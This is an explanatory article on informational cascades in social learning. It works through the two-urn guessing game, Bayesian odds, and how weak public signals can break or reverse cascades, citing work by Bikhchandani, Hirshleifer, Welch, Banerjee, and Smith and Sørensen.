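# How fragile informational cascades are, and whether a small public signal can reverse them

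## What is an informational cascade?

An informational cascade occurs when each person's best choice is the same action regardless of their private evidence, because the choices they have seen others make outweigh it. The idea comes from the economics of social learning, which studies how people revise their beliefs by observing one another. Cascades can form among people who reason correctly and have no wish to conform. They can also settle on the wrong action even when the group as a whole has ample evidence for the right one. The theory also implies that a cascade is easy to break, however many people have joined it.

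### The urn game

A guessing game with two urns illustrates the mechanism with little arithmetic. The red urn holds two red balls and one blue, and the blue urn holds two blue balls and one red. The experimenter picks an urn by a fair coin toss and does not reveal which. Players then take turns drawing a ball from it, looking at the ball in private, putting it back and announcing a guess about the urn. Each player hears all the earlier guesses but sees none of the earlier balls. A correct guess earns a fixed prize, regardless of what anyone else guesses. Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, ran a similar game with paid subjects.

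Each draw is a private signal, meaning evidence that only one decision-maker sees. Its accuracy, the probability that it points to the true state, is two in three. If the experimenter drew a ball and showed it to the whole room, that ball would be a public signal, which every later decision-maker sees. The basic game has no public signals, but the players all see the list of guesses. From that list anyone, even an onlooker who has drawn nothing, can work out the public belief, which is the probability of a state given only what everyone can see.

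Working it out takes Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The rule is simplest in odds. A probability of two thirds for the red urn is the same as odds of 2 to 1 on it, and

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if one state is true than if the other is. A red ball comes up two times in three from the red urn and one time in three from the blue, so it has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of the red urn. A blue ball has a ratio of ½. The draws are independent given the urn, so the ratios multiply: two reds and a blue make 2 × 2 × ½ = 2, and one red and one blue cancel. (To get back from odds of *x* to 1 to a probability, divide *x* by *x* + 1.)

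By rule, a player whose odds are exactly 1 to 1 tosses a fair coin, because the player is indifferent between the two guesses.

Suppose the first player draws a red ball. The player's odds on the red urn rise from 1:1 to 2:1, so the player guesses red. Everyone can infer the ball's color from this guess, so the public odds also become 2:1.

The second player starts with odds of 2 to 1 in favor of red. Drawing a red ball would raise the odds to 4 to 1, and the player would guess red. Drawing a blue ball would cancel the first player's red, leaving the odds at 1 to 1, and the player would flip a coin to decide. Suppose the second player announces red.

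The third player cannot tell whether that guess came from a red ball or from a blue ball and a coin toss. If the urn is red, the second player guesses red with probability ⅔ + ⅓ × ½ = 5/6. If the urn is blue, the probability is ⅓ + ⅔ × ½ = ⅔. The likelihood ratio of the second guess is therefore 5/6 ÷ ⅔ = 5/4, compared with 2 for a visible red ball, and the public odds move from 2 to 5/2. If the third player then draws a blue ball, the odds fall to 5/2 × ½ = 5/4, which still favours the red urn by about 56% to 44%. The best guess is red, as it would be after a red ball, so from this point the draw no longer affects the guess.

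The fourth player knows that the third would have guessed red under either urn, so the third guess has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the public odds stay at 5 to 2. The fourth player therefore faces the same problem as the third and solves it the same way, as does every later player.

| Player | Guesses heard so far | Public odds on the red urn | Odds after a red ball | Odds after a blue ball | Best guess |
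|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | none | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 2 | matches the ball |
| Second | red | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 1 to 1 | red after a red ball, coin toss after a blue |
| Third | red, red | 5 to 2 | 5 to 1 | 5 to 4 | red either way |
| Fourth | red, red, red | 5 to 2 | 5 to 1 | 5 to 4 | red either way |

From the third player on, the game is in an informational cascade. It is also in a herd, meaning that everyone acts alike from some point on, whether or not they still use their own signals. A list of announcements does not always show whether a herd is also a cascade. Four players who guessed in isolation and each drew a red ball would also announce red four times, and every guess would be informative. In the cascade, the third and fourth players would announce red whatever they drew. A cascade in the urn game always produces a herd, though herds can also form without cascades.

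If the second player had announced blue, everyone could have inferred that they drew a blue ball, since they would have guessed red after drawing a red one. The two balls would cancel, the public odds would return to 1 to 1, and the third player would be in the same position as the first. More generally, a cascade starts as soon as one colour leads by two guesses. A player therefore needs to know only which colour leads and by how much, and a lead of more than two gives no more information than a lead of two.

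Cascades usually start quickly. If the urn is red, the first two guesses start a cascade on red with probability 5/9 and a cascade on blue with probability 2/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases, the guesses split and the process starts again with the next pair. The chance that no cascade has started after ten players is about 1 in 1,800. The eventual cascade is right with probability 5/7 and wrong with probability 2/7, which matches the public odds of 5 to 2 that stay fixed once a cascade starts.

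### Where the theory came from

Three papers published in 1992 introduced the idea to economics. In one of them, *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee modelled people searching a continuous range of options for the only one that has a payoff. His most quoted example, which he credits to an anonymous referee, is simpler. A hundred people choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A is slightly more likely to be the better one, by 51% to 49%, and each person also has an equally reliable private tip. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A arrives first and chooses A. The second person's tip for B cancels the first person's tip for A, so she relies on the initial odds and also chooses A. She would have chosen A with either tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position as she was.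 All hundred end up at A, although their pooled evidence makes it practically certain that B is better. The slight initial lean towards A plays the same role as the second red guess in the urn game, so the cascade starts one person sooner.

Welch (1992), in *Sequential Sales, Learning, and Cascades*, applied the same logic to companies selling shares to the public for the first time. When investors decide one after another, later ones learn from the earlier purchases and soon ignore their own information, so offerings succeed or fail quickly. Welch concluded that an issuer may set the price low enough to rule out failure, and that an underwriter may prefer to spread the sale over a more segmented market, where investors communicate less.

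The tie-breaking coin comes from the third paper, *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992), which uses it in a simple example with two possible signals. In the paper's general model, an indifferent person always adopts the behaviour in question. The paper sets out to explain both why people conform and why mass behaviour changes abruptly, and it reviews four existing explanations of conformity. The first three are that people may punish deviants, gain directly from doing what others do (as with a shared technical standard), or like to conform. Each of these can hold a society to a bad choice, but each also makes conformity more robust as more people join, so small shocks should not disturb it. The fourth is that people tell one another what they know. This leads towards correct choices if communication is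 easy and credible, so it does not explain why societies settle on wrong ones.

The older theories did not fit the episodes that Bikhchandani and colleagues wanted to explain. Unmarried couples living together caused scandal in the 1950s and drew little notice in the 1980s. Campuses that were full of protest in the 1960s later went quiet. The rejection of communism began in Poland and spread rapidly through Eastern Europe. Under the older theories, a small shock moves a crowd only if people happen to be near the borderline between two actions. Bikhchandani and colleagues argued that cascades routinely bring people near that borderline, and the third player in the urn game, who guesses red at 56%, is a fair example. The episodes illustrate their argument but do not test it. They grant that sanctions, direct gains from coordination and a taste for conformity may operate alongside cascades in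 many of their cases, and a sudden change in behaviour does not by itself reveal which of these was holding the old behaviour in place.

The survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer, Tamuz and Welch, 2021) treats Banerjee's "herding" as essentially the same as a cascade, but warns that economists now use "herding" in several senses. It also defines cascades for each individual, so one person can be in a cascade, acting regardless of their own signal, even if no long run of imitators follows.

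### Seeing signals and seeing actions

The outcome of the urn game depends on players hearing each other's guesses without seeing each other's balls. Suppose instead that each player, after guessing, leaves a record of the ball on the table for everyone to inspect. Bikhchandani and colleagues compared these two arrangements in their 1992 paper and found that, for any given order of signals, behaviour is identical under both until a cascade begins, and then diverges.

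Suppose five players draw red, red, blue, blue and blue, in that order. If everyone can see the balls, the public odds after two draws are 4 to 1 for red. The third player's blue ball lowers them to 2 to 1, so the third player guesses red despite drawing blue. The fourth player sees that blue ball and draws another, which makes the odds even, so the fourth player tosses a coin. The fifth player starts from those even odds, draws blue and guesses blue. If players can see only the guesses, the third, fourth and fifth players all guess red, and so does everyone after them.

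The third player disregards the blue ball whether the balls or only the guesses are visible, so the harm comes from later players not seeing the ball. They could still use it as evidence if they saw it, but they can't infer its color from the guess. An action reveals something about a signal only if a different signal would have led to a different action, and in a cascade the player would act the same way whatever the signal. In Banerjee's statistical terms, choices are not always "sufficient statistics" for the information behind them, meaning that others cannot always work out everything relevant the chooser knew from the choice alone.

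The gap between the evidence in the balls and the evidence in the guesses grows with the length of the sequence. Suppose 99 draws come out in the proportions typical of the red urn, 66 red and 33 blue. If everyone could see the balls, the surplus of 33 reds would put the odds in favor of the red urn at 2³³ to 1, more than eight billion to one. If players see only the guesses, a cascade on red leaves the public odds at 5 to 2 after 99 players, the same as after two. A late player who knows the whole history of guesses is right 71% of the time, compared with 67% for someone who ignores everyone else and trusts a single ball.

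If the players kept using their own draws for longer, their guesses would together make the answer nearly certain, but the growing evidence would also give later players a reason to ignore their own draws. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved, for a broad class of signals with finitely many values, that the probability that a cascade has started approaches one as the line grows. If a person far down the line were still acting on their own signal, all the earlier actions would have been informative. Together, those actions would make the true state almost certain, so one more private signal could hardly matter. In practice, a cascade usually starts long before near-certainty, as soon as the public evidence outweighs one person's signal.

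None of the players is making a mistake. The third player who holds a blue ball but guesses red has a 56% chance of winning the prize, compared with 44% for guessing blue. This hurts later players, who would have learned something from a guess that matched the ball. Banerjee used the term "herd externality" for the harm that one person's sensible choice does to others in this way.

Changing the tie-breaking rule can help everyone from the third player onwards without making the second worse off. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues have an indifferent player follow their own signal instead of flipping a coin. The second player in the urn game is indifferent only at even odds, when both guesses are equally good. But under this rule two matching guesses reveal two matching balls, so the cascade begins at public odds of 4 to 1 instead of 5 to 2, and the eventual chance that it is correct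 rises from 71% to 80%.

A more drastic remedy is to stop early players from hearing one another's guesses. If the first 99 had to write down their guesses before hearing any others, each guess would reveal the ball that player had drawn, and the hundredth player would almost always know which urn it was. Banerjee showed that in his own model, if the population is large enough, people who did not yet know their place in the line could all agree to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices.

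## How small a public signal can break a cascade?

In the urn game, the public odds in a red cascade stay at 5 to 2 however many players join it, so changing the guesses takes no more evidence in a long cascade than in a short one. It takes very little evidence to break the cascade, that is, to make the next player's guess depend on their own ball again. A broken cascade may re-form on the same colour. Reversing the cascade, so that players guess the other colour, takes a good deal more evidence.

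### The evidence inside a cascade

The figure of 5 to 2 is for balls that are accurate two times in three. In 1992, Bikhchandani and colleagues gave a formula for any accuracy *p*, and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Exchange as Informational Cascades*, a set of Ohio State University lecture notes on their paper, derives it line by line.

Suppose the urn is red. The first player guesses red with probability *p*. The second player then guesses red either after a red ball, with probability *p*, or after a blue ball and a coin toss, with probability (1 − *p*)/2. These add up to (1 + *p*)/2, so two correct guesses in a row have probability *p*(1 + *p*)/2. By the same reasoning, two wrong guesses in a row have probability (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*)/2. If the guesses split, the next pair starts afresh. The chance that the eventual cascade is correct is therefore the probability of two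 correct guesses divided by the probability of two matching guesses of either kind, which simplifies to

probability of a correct cascade = *p*(*p* + 1) / (2(1 − *p* + *p*²))

With *p* = 2/3 this is (10/9) ÷ (14/9) = 5/7, or 71%. With *p* = 3/4 it is (21/16) ÷ (26/16) = 21/26, or 81%.

Written as odds, the same quantity splits into two factors:

public odds inside a cascade = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 + *p*)/(2 − *p*)

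The two factors are the likelihood ratios of the first and second guesses, which in the urn game are 2 and 5/4.

### The two thresholds

Suppose a red cascade is under way and the experimenter announces evidence for blue. Everyone hears it, knows that its accuracy is *q*, and trusts the announcer. Evidence of accuracy *q* has a likelihood ratio of *q*/(1 − *q*), so it outweighs any opposing belief held with a probability below *q*. For example, a 60% signal for blue overturns a 56% belief in red but not a 71% belief.

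In a red cascade, a player who draws a blue ball still believes the urn is red with probability 5/9, or about 56%. A public announcement that the urn is blue changes this player's guess to blue if its accuracy is above 5/9. A player with a red ball would still guess red, so guesses depend on the ball again and the cascade has broken.

A player who draws a red ball believes the urn is red with probability 5/6, or about 83%. Only an announcement of blue with an accuracy above that can make this player guess blue too. Everyone then guesses blue whatever they draw, so a cascade on blue replaces the cascade on red without anyone using their own ball in between.

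An announcement with an accuracy below 5/9 has no visible effect, because players keep guessing red whichever colour of ball they draw. It still lowers the public odds, so a later announcement can build on it. One signal with an accuracy of 54% leaves the cascade in place, but two independent ones have a joint likelihood ratio of about 1.38, which exceeds the 5/4 needed to break it. Signals can also combine to reverse the cascade, which requires a likelihood ratio above 5. Two blue balls drawn in public have a ratio of 4, which is not quite enough, while three have a ratio of 8, which is.

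For a general accuracy *p*, the lecture notes from Ohio State University give the belief of a person whose signal contradicts the cascade as (1 + *p*)/3. That is also the accuracy at which a public signal starts to break it. Since (1 + *p*)/3 is smaller than *p* whenever *p* exceeds one half, a public signal that is weaker than a single private signal is always enough. Doing the same sums for several accuracies gives these thresholds:

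| Accuracy of each private signal | Chance that the cascade is correct | Public accuracy needed to break it | Public accuracy needed to reverse it at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 53% | 72% |
| 67% | 71% | 56% | 83% |
| 75% | 81% | 58% | 93% |
| 90% | 94% | 63% | 99% |

The gap between the two thresholds widens as private signals become more accurate. When private signals are 90% accurate, a cascade is almost always right, and only near-certain evidence reverses it at once. But a public signal that is only 63% accurate breaks it, because a person whose private signal contradicts the cascade was barely persuaded to follow it.

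Bikhchandani and colleagues showed in Result 3 of their 1992 paper that a public signal less informative than one person's private signal can break a cascade of any length. They reasoned that the signal has to offset only the action of the last person before the cascade began, which in the urn game is the diluted second guess with its ratio of 5/4. They argued, for example, that a large part of society already smoking is no reason to stop investigating the effects of smoking. The lecture notes describe a person about a hundred places after the cascade began who holds a contrary private signal and hears an equally accurate contrary public one. In the urn game, that person's odds on red are 5/2 × ½ × ½ = 5/8, a probability of about 38%, and they would be the same for the thousandth person.

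### The formal definition of fragility

Result 3 depends slightly on the tie-breaking rule. Under the coin-toss rule, a public signal somewhat weaker than a private one can break the cascade. In the later version of the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, indifferent players follow their own signal, and the public signal must be at least as accurate as a private one. The public odds inside a cascade are then 4 to 1 on red, so a player with a blue ball holds odds of 2 to 1 on red. A public signal weaker than a private one doesn't change this player's choice. An equally accurate one leaves the player indifferent, so the player follows the blue ball and the cascade breaks.

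The survey's formal definition covers both cases. In the May 2021 version, Bikhchandani and colleagues call a cascade fragile if publicly disclosing one signal, drawn from the same distribution as a single person's private signal, would with positive probability make the next person's action depend on their own signal. Because this definition only requires that the cascade could break, a cascade can be fragile even if no single disclosure of this kind would reverse it, as in the urn game.

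The qualifier "with positive probability" is needed because a disclosed ball may agree with the crowd. If the experimenter publicly draws one ball during a red cascade in the urn game, it is blue with probability 5/7 × 1/3 + 2/7 × 2/3 = 3/7. A fragile cascade therefore survives such a draw slightly more often than it breaks.

With more than two kinds of signal, the probability can be far smaller. The later version of the survey includes what Bikhchandani and colleagues call the Two-Signal Principle, which says that, under suitable conditions, the evidence in a line of actions is always less than two copies of the strongest signal anyone could receive. Once the evidence exceeds one such signal, nobody's private evidence can outweigh it, so a cascade starts and the evidence stops growing. A public signal of the strongest kind, pointing the other way, therefore leaves less than one strong signal's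 worth of evidence for the crowd's choice, and a person who privately holds another strong contrary signal will act on it. But if such strong signals are rare, a cascade can meet the definition of fragility and still withstand nearly every disclosure.

### What happens after a cascade breaks

Suppose the public draw does produce a blue ball. It halves the public odds on red, from 5 to 2 down to 5 to 4. Red is still the better bet on public evidence alone, but it no longer outweighs a blue ball in the hand. The next player guesses whatever colour they draw, which reveals the ball to everyone else. There are then only two situations in which players use their own balls:

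| Public odds on the red urn | If the next player draws red | If the next player draws blue |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 4 | guesses red; the odds return to 5 to 2 and the red cascade re-forms | guesses blue; the odds move to 5 to 8 |
| 5 to 8 | guesses red; the odds return to 5 to 4 | guesses blue; the odds move to 5 to 16 and a blue cascade starts |

The red cascade needs only one more red ball, whereas a blue cascade needs two blue ones in succession. If the red cascade was wrong, the urn is blue and each draw is blue with probability 2/3. Let *x* be the chance, starting from 5 to 4, that the players end in the blue cascade. The next ball must be blue. After that, either the following ball is blue too, or it is red and the players are back where they started. So

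*x* = 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × *x*) = 4/9 + 2/9 × *x*

which gives *x* = 4/7, or 57%. In the other 43% of cases the wrong cascade re-forms.

If the red cascade was right and the public ball was misleading, each draw has a 1/3 probability of being blue. The probability *y* that the cascade reverses is then given by *y* = 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × *y*), so *y* = 1/7. A correct cascade therefore survives a misleading signal six times in seven.

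The arithmetic can be checked because a Bayesian's expected future belief must equal their current belief. Just after the blue public ball, the belief in the red urn is 5/9. The players then end in a blue cascade with overall probability 5/9 × 1/7 + 4/9 × 4/7 = 1/3 and in a red one with probability 2/3. The belief in the red urn is 5/7 in the red cascade and 5/21 in the blue one, so the expected belief is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 5/21 = 5/9, which matches the starting belief.

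On average, only about two players use their own balls before a new cascade starts. Anyone who watches only the guesses can miss the break entirely. If the first player after the public ball draws red, the guesses continue red without a gap, even though that player's guess depended on their own ball. With a blue urn, this happens a third of the time. An unbroken run of identical choices after a contrary disclosure is therefore weak evidence that the disclosure failed to break the cascade.

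A more accurate signal improves the odds of a change in steps:

| Accuracy of the contrary public signal | What the next player does | Chance that a wrong cascade ends right | Chance that a right cascade ends wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 5/9 | guesses red with either ball | 0 | 0 |
| between 5/9 and 5/7 | follows the ball | 4/7 | 1/7 |
| between 5/7 and 5/6 | follows the ball | 6/7 | 3/7 |
| above 5/6 | guesses blue with either ball | 1 | 1 |

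The steps arise because the players' own balls determine the outcome once the cascade has broken, and the public signal affects only how many balls of each colour are needed to settle it. A wrong cascade is therefore as likely to end in the right choice after a contrary signal of 57% accuracy as after one of 70%. The 70% signal is still more useful because it points the wrong way less often. Above an accuracy of 5/6, everyone follows the public signal whatever their own balls show, even when it is wrong.

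When a cascade re-forms on red, the public odds return to 5 to 2, so a failed attempt to break it doesn't make the next one harder. Each later contrary ball has the same 4/7 chance of correcting a wrong cascade, provided the players have settled again in between. The chance that at least one of three such attempts succeeds is 1 − (3/7)³, or 92%.

### Disclosure before the first choice

Bikhchandani and colleagues found in their 1992 paper (Result 2) that releasing public information before the first decision can leave some people worse off on average, even though everyone interprets it correctly. The release adds information, but it also changes what early people do, and therefore what later people can learn from them.

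The proof is a numerical example. People decide in turn whether to adopt something that costs 0.555 and is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0. Each has a private signal that can be low, middling or high. After a middling signal, the chance that it is worth 1 is 56%, so its expected value is 0.56, just above the cost. The first person therefore adopts after a middling or high signal and rejects after a low one. Anyone who sees the first person adopt can infer that this person's signal was not low.

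Now suppose the authorities first publish a signal that is right only 51% of the time. If it is unfavourable, it lowers the first person's 56% to 55.01%, just below the cost, so the first person now rejects after a middling signal as well as a low one. A rejection therefore no longer reveals a low signal. The second person's expected gain falls by roughly a quarter, from 0.0425 to about 0.031, while the first person gains about 0.0015. The example relies on a first person who is almost indifferent, so it shows that harm is possible but not how common it is. Bikhchandani and colleagues nevertheless took it as a reason to doubt that health authorities should hurry to publish sketchy findings. They gave the example of early medical reports that oat bran lowered cholesterol, which set off a fad. A further study ended the fad, and a later one found a moderate benefit after all. They expected compelling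 evidence, such as that on smoking, to benefit everyone.

A survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes a simpler way this harm can arise. If the experimenter opens the urn game with a public signal slightly more accurate than a single ball, the first player does best to follow it, and so does everyone after. Because they all rely on that one signal, late players are right about 67% of the time, compared with 71% without it. If the public signal is slightly less accurate than a ball, the first player still follows the ball, so the guess adds to the public evidence and the eventual chance of being right rises to about 76%. In the urn game, only opening signals with an accuracy between 2/3 and 5/7 lower late players' chance of being right, because a signal more accurate than 5/7 is right more often than the cascade it replaces.

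The survey calls the general tendency the "principle of countervailing adjustment". Whatever makes people better informed at the start also makes them stop using their own signals sooner, and the loss to later people can exceed the direct gain.

A well-informed first mover has the same effect as an opening announcement. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved in their Result 1 that if the person with the most accurate signal decides first, everyone else copies that person, and a cascade starts with the second person. If all the others have equally accurate signals, everyone from the third person on is better off when the first person's signal is slightly less accurate than theirs than when it is slightly more accurate. In the urn game, these two cases lead to the same 76% and 67% as the opening announcements, because the first guess fully reveals the first player's signal.

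It may therefore be better for the least informed to act first. Bikhchandani and colleagues noted that this order would be hard to bring about on its own. If people lose something by waiting, the person with the best signal has the least to gain from seeing what others do and is likely to go first. Some institutions require the opposite order. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues report that the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of the ancient Hebrews, voted from the most junior to the most senior, according to the Talmud, and that US Navy courts follow a similar order today.

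### Well-informed latecomers

An expert who arrives late can break a cascade, but this is harder than breaking one with a public signal from the experimenter. The next player can combine a public signal with their own ball, while the expert has only one private signal to outweigh the public belief. In the urn game, the public belief gives the crowd's choice a 5/7 chance of being right, so an expert with a contrary signal goes against the crowd only if that signal's accuracy exceeds 5/7, or about 71%.

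Suppose an expert with a 75% signal guesses blue, and everyone knows the signal's accuracy. The guess reveals the expert's signal, and the public odds on red fall from 5/2 to 5/2 × 1/3 = 5/6. Blue is now slightly ahead, so the next player follows their own ball and the cascade breaks. If the expert's signal had agreed with the crowd, the guess would have raised the odds on red to 15/2. Unlike an ordinary follower, an expert who joins a cascade adds evidence for it. Experimenters later tested the fragility of cascades in the laboratory using better-informed latecomers.

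The others must know that the latecomer is an expert. A player of ordinary accuracy never guesses blue in a red cascade, so an unrecognised expert who does so appears to have made a mistake. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume in their model that people infer nothing from such a guess and carry on as though the player had conformed. Similarly, they advise anyone promoting a useful innovation, such as a better sanitary method in a village, to focus on the first and best-informed person if the community will not notice that someone else has become better informed. The others will copy the first person's choice anyway.

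A person can also be better informed by having seen two crowds. Bikhchandani and colleagues imagined opposite cascades in France and Britain and one person who can observe both. In the urn game, if two rooms draw from the same urn and settle on different colours, the evidence from one cancels out the evidence from the other, so a visitor who knows both histories is back at even odds and relies on their own ball. If people in France and Britain can see what the person who observed both cascades chooses, that choice may break one of them. Bikhchandani and colleagues concluded that it can be useful to keep groups apart at first and bring them together later, so that people can then draw on several cascades instead of one.

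### Disclosure after a cascade has begun

Once a cascade has started, public information no longer does the harm described in Result 2. Bikhchandani and colleagues state in Proposition 2 of their 1992 paper that everyone in a cascade welcomes a public disclosure if everyone's signals come from the same distribution. A disclosure before the first choice can harm people by making others' actions less informative, but actions during a cascade already convey nothing, so a disclosure then can only add information.

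The proposition holds only on average, because any one disclosure may be misleading. If the experimenter draws one ball in public during a cascade in the urn game, the next player's chance of being right rises from 71% to 16/21, or 76%. The long-run chance rises to 79%, because players after the disclosure may reveal their own balls before a new cascade starts. This figure follows from the probabilities already worked out. The original cascade is right with probability 5/7. To this we add the chance that it is wrong (2/7), the signal is correct (2/3) and the game then ends in a right cascade (4/7), and subtract the chance that it is right (5/7), the signal is misleading (1/3) and the game then ends in a wrong one (1/7). The result is 116/147.

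One disclosure thus removes only about a quarter of the errors. Under Proposition 3, however, people eventually settle into the correct cascade if there is some fixed minimum chance of a further independent public signal before each person chooses. This follows from the law of large numbers, since the accumulated public signals alone eventually identify the true state.

"Eventually" could mean after a very long time, and Bikhchandani and colleagues called the proposition only moderate grounds for optimism. They therefore calculated the chance of being in the correct cascade by the thousandth person when private and public signals are equally accurate. With an accuracy of 0.75, the chance is 0.81 (21/26 in the formula) with no public releases, 0.86 with an average of one release per thousand people, and 0.98 with an average of ten. Ten releases per thousand people therefore prevent about nine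 in ten of the errors that occur with none.

Public signals that agree with a cascade make it harder to break. If the experimenter's public ball is red during a red cascade, the public odds in favour of the red urn rise from 5:2 to 5:1. A player with a blue ball now gives the red urn a probability of 5/7, and a single contrary public ball is no longer enough to change that player's guess, so the cascade is no longer fragile by the survey's definition. A cascade's strength therefore depends on the number of independent public confirmations, and a long cascade can be robust if people have seen plenty of outside evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues found that with a signal accuracy of only 0.65 and ten public releases per thousand people, the favourable signals that people can infer outnumber the unfavourable ones by an average of 4.6 after a thousand decisions. In a basic cascade, that lead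 is at most two.

New evidence can become less frequent over time. In *How fragile are information cascades?*, Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017) studied a version of the urn game in which some players, called revealers, ignore everyone else and announce the colour of their own ball. Nobody knows which players are revealers, but everyone knows how likely one is at each place in the line. During a red cascade, only the occasional guesses of blue are informative. Two thirds of the revealers guess blue if the urn is blue, but only a third do if it is red. By counting the blue guesses, later players can eventually tell whether the cascade is wrong.

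Revealers help later players but are themselves wrong a third of the time, so there is a trade-off in how many to have. Peres and colleagues proved that the best policy makes the player at place *t* a revealer with probability proportional to 1/*t*, and that the chance of a wrong guess then also falls in proportion to 1/*t*. If the probability of a revealer falls so fast that their total number stays finite, a wrong cascade can last forever. For balls of two-thirds accuracy, their formula puts the probability of a revealer at about 35/*t* and the chance of error at about 12/*t*. At the thousandth place, that is roughly one revealer in thirty and an error rate near 1%, compared with 20% in the same game without revealers. These are long-run approximations, but they indicate that a little independent evidence is enough if it keeps arriving, since the number of revealers needed grows only with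 the logarithm of the number of players.

These calculations all assume two possible states, in which case a disclosure that only breaks a cascade gives people another chance to reach the right answer but does not guarantee it. Chen (2026) notes in *Herding with Multiple States* that with two states and finitely many actions, the starting belief does not affect whether people can herd on the wrong action, as long as it rules out neither state. With three or more states, the starting belief can matter. In Chen's example, one action is best in states 1 and 3 and another is best in state 2. Some public beliefs immediately start a cascade on the first action, but from almost every starting belief outside that region, people eventually learn the right action. A public disclosure acts like a new starting belief, so in this example a single disclosure that moved the public belief out of the cascade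 region would nearly always lead people to the right action in the end. The example requires private signals that can be arbitrarily strong evidence for state 2 over either of the other states taken singly, and a single ball from an urn is never that informative.

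## Does the result survive in more realistic models?

In the urn game, the public belief stops changing once a cascade starts, so the thousandth follower is as easy to sway as the third. But long herds become harder to move than short ones if evidence keeps arriving during the herd, and easier if old evidence goes out of date. Rewarding people for agreeing with others also makes a herd harder to move, without adding any evidence.

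### Signals of varying strength

Every ball in the urn game is equally good evidence, but in most real decisions some people know far more than others. Smith and Sørensen (1996), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, let private signals vary in strength and found that a herd must still form, although a cascade may never begin. The herd can be wrong if signals are bounded, meaning that there is a limit to how strong any one person's evidence can be, but not if they are unbounded.

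With a small change to the urn game, a herd can exist without a cascade. Instead of drawing a ball, each player gets a private reading between 1/3 and 2/3, which is the probability of the red urn given that reading alone. All readings in this range are equally likely before anyone knows the urn. A player acting alone is right 58% of the time. If the first players all guess red, the public odds on red rise from 1 to 1.40, 1.65, 1.80 and 1.89, approaching 2 but never reaching it. At odds of 2, even a reading of 1/3 would only produce a tie. Because the odds stay below 2, a player whose reading is close enough to 1/3 still guesses blue, so no cascade ever starts. But such readings soon become so improbable that a wrong herd can last forever.

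Cascades are still fragile in this model. Suppose that late in a red herd, players see a public signal for blue that is 58% accurate, as accurate as one player acting alone. The odds that the urn is red fall from about 2 to 1 to about 10 to 7. The chance that the next player guesses blue rises from almost nothing to 30% if the urn is blue, and to 18% if it is red. A signal needs no minimum accuracy to have an effect, since even a very weak contrary signal makes a blue guess somewhat more likely.

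If readings can instead fall anywhere between 0 and 1, signals are unbounded and the result changes. A player acting alone is now right 75% of the time, and each red guess in an unbroken run adds exactly 2 to the public odds on red. The table compares two events that might follow such a run.

| Red guesses in a row | Public odds on red | After a public signal for blue, 75% accurate | After one player guesses blue |
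|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | even | 2.3 to 1 on blue |
| 10 | 21 to 1 | 7 to 1 on red | 2.0 to 1 on blue |
| 100 | 201 to 1 | 67 to 1 on red | 2.0 to 1 on blue |
| 1,000 | 2,001 to 1 | 667 to 1 on red | 2.0 to 1 on blue |

A public signal as accurate as one typical player therefore has less and less effect as the herd grows, but one contrary guess overturns a herd of any length. At odds of 201 to 1, only a player whose own reading put the chance of the red urn below 1 in 202 would guess blue. Everyone can infer from a blue guess that this player's reading outweighed the whole history, so blue becomes the better bet for anyone without strong evidence of their own.

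Contrary guesses become rarer as the herd grows, and they do so faster when the herd is right. After *n* red guesses, the next player guesses blue with probability about 1/*n* if the urn is blue and about 1/(4*n*²) if it is red. Summed over all *n*, the first probability is infinite, so a wrong herd is certain to break eventually. The second sum is finite, so a correct herd may never break. If the urn is blue, a run of red guesses starting with the first player survives 100 players about once in 315 games. If the urn is red, the run lasts forever with probability 2/π, or 64%.

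A single contrary guess is powerful only if everyone trusts that the dissenter reasoned correctly. According to Ohio State University lecture notes on Smith and Sørensen's article, someone who goes against a herd may have had a strong signal or may have been irrational. Even a low error rate weakens the effect of a contrary guess. If each player has a 1% chance of announcing the wrong colour by accident, a blue guess lowers public odds of 201 to 1 to only about 102 to 1. This is because most blue guesses at that stage would be accidents if the herd were right, and about half would be accidents even if it were wrong.

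People may also want different things. Smith and Sørensen (2000) allowed for this in the published version of their paper and found an outcome they called confounded learning, in which choices stay split forever and people never learn the truth from them. For example, shoppers may see others buy or pass over an unlabelled cider, when some prefer sweet cider and some prefer dry. At a certain public belief, the two groups together may buy it at the same rate whether it is sweet or dry. Later shoppers then learn nothing from sales, although each shopper still uses private evidence. A public signal moves the belief away from that point, but later choices can bring it back.

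When there are more than two possible states, learning does not require unbounded signals. In *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs*, Kartik, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2021) replaced that requirement with a condition on preferences and information together. For any wrong action, someone must be able to receive evidence strong enough to abandon it, even if that evidence does not identify the right one. Measurements with bell-shaped errors can meet this condition when they fail the older one. A very high reading, for example, can rule out a low value but never single out a middle value from the values on both sides of it.

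### More than two choices

A guess of red or blue shows which urn a player thinks is more likely, but not how confident they are. Suppose that players instead report the probability of the red urn, with a penalty equal to the square of their error. Each player then does best by reporting their actual belief, and later players can work out the color of every ball from the reports. The public odds are the same as if every ball had been shown publicly, however long the line.

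Lee (1993), in *On the Convergence of Informational Cascades*, studied choices from a continuous range of actions. Bikhchandani and colleagues had cited an earlier version of his work for the finding that behaviour in this setting generally converges to the correct action. Small differences in belief lead to small differences in action, so private evidence continues to reach later people. People in Banerjee's model herd on wrong options despite having a continuous range. Bikhchandani and colleagues attributed this to the model's unusual payoffs, under which an option close to the correct one is no better than one far from it, so nobody gains by adjusting a little.

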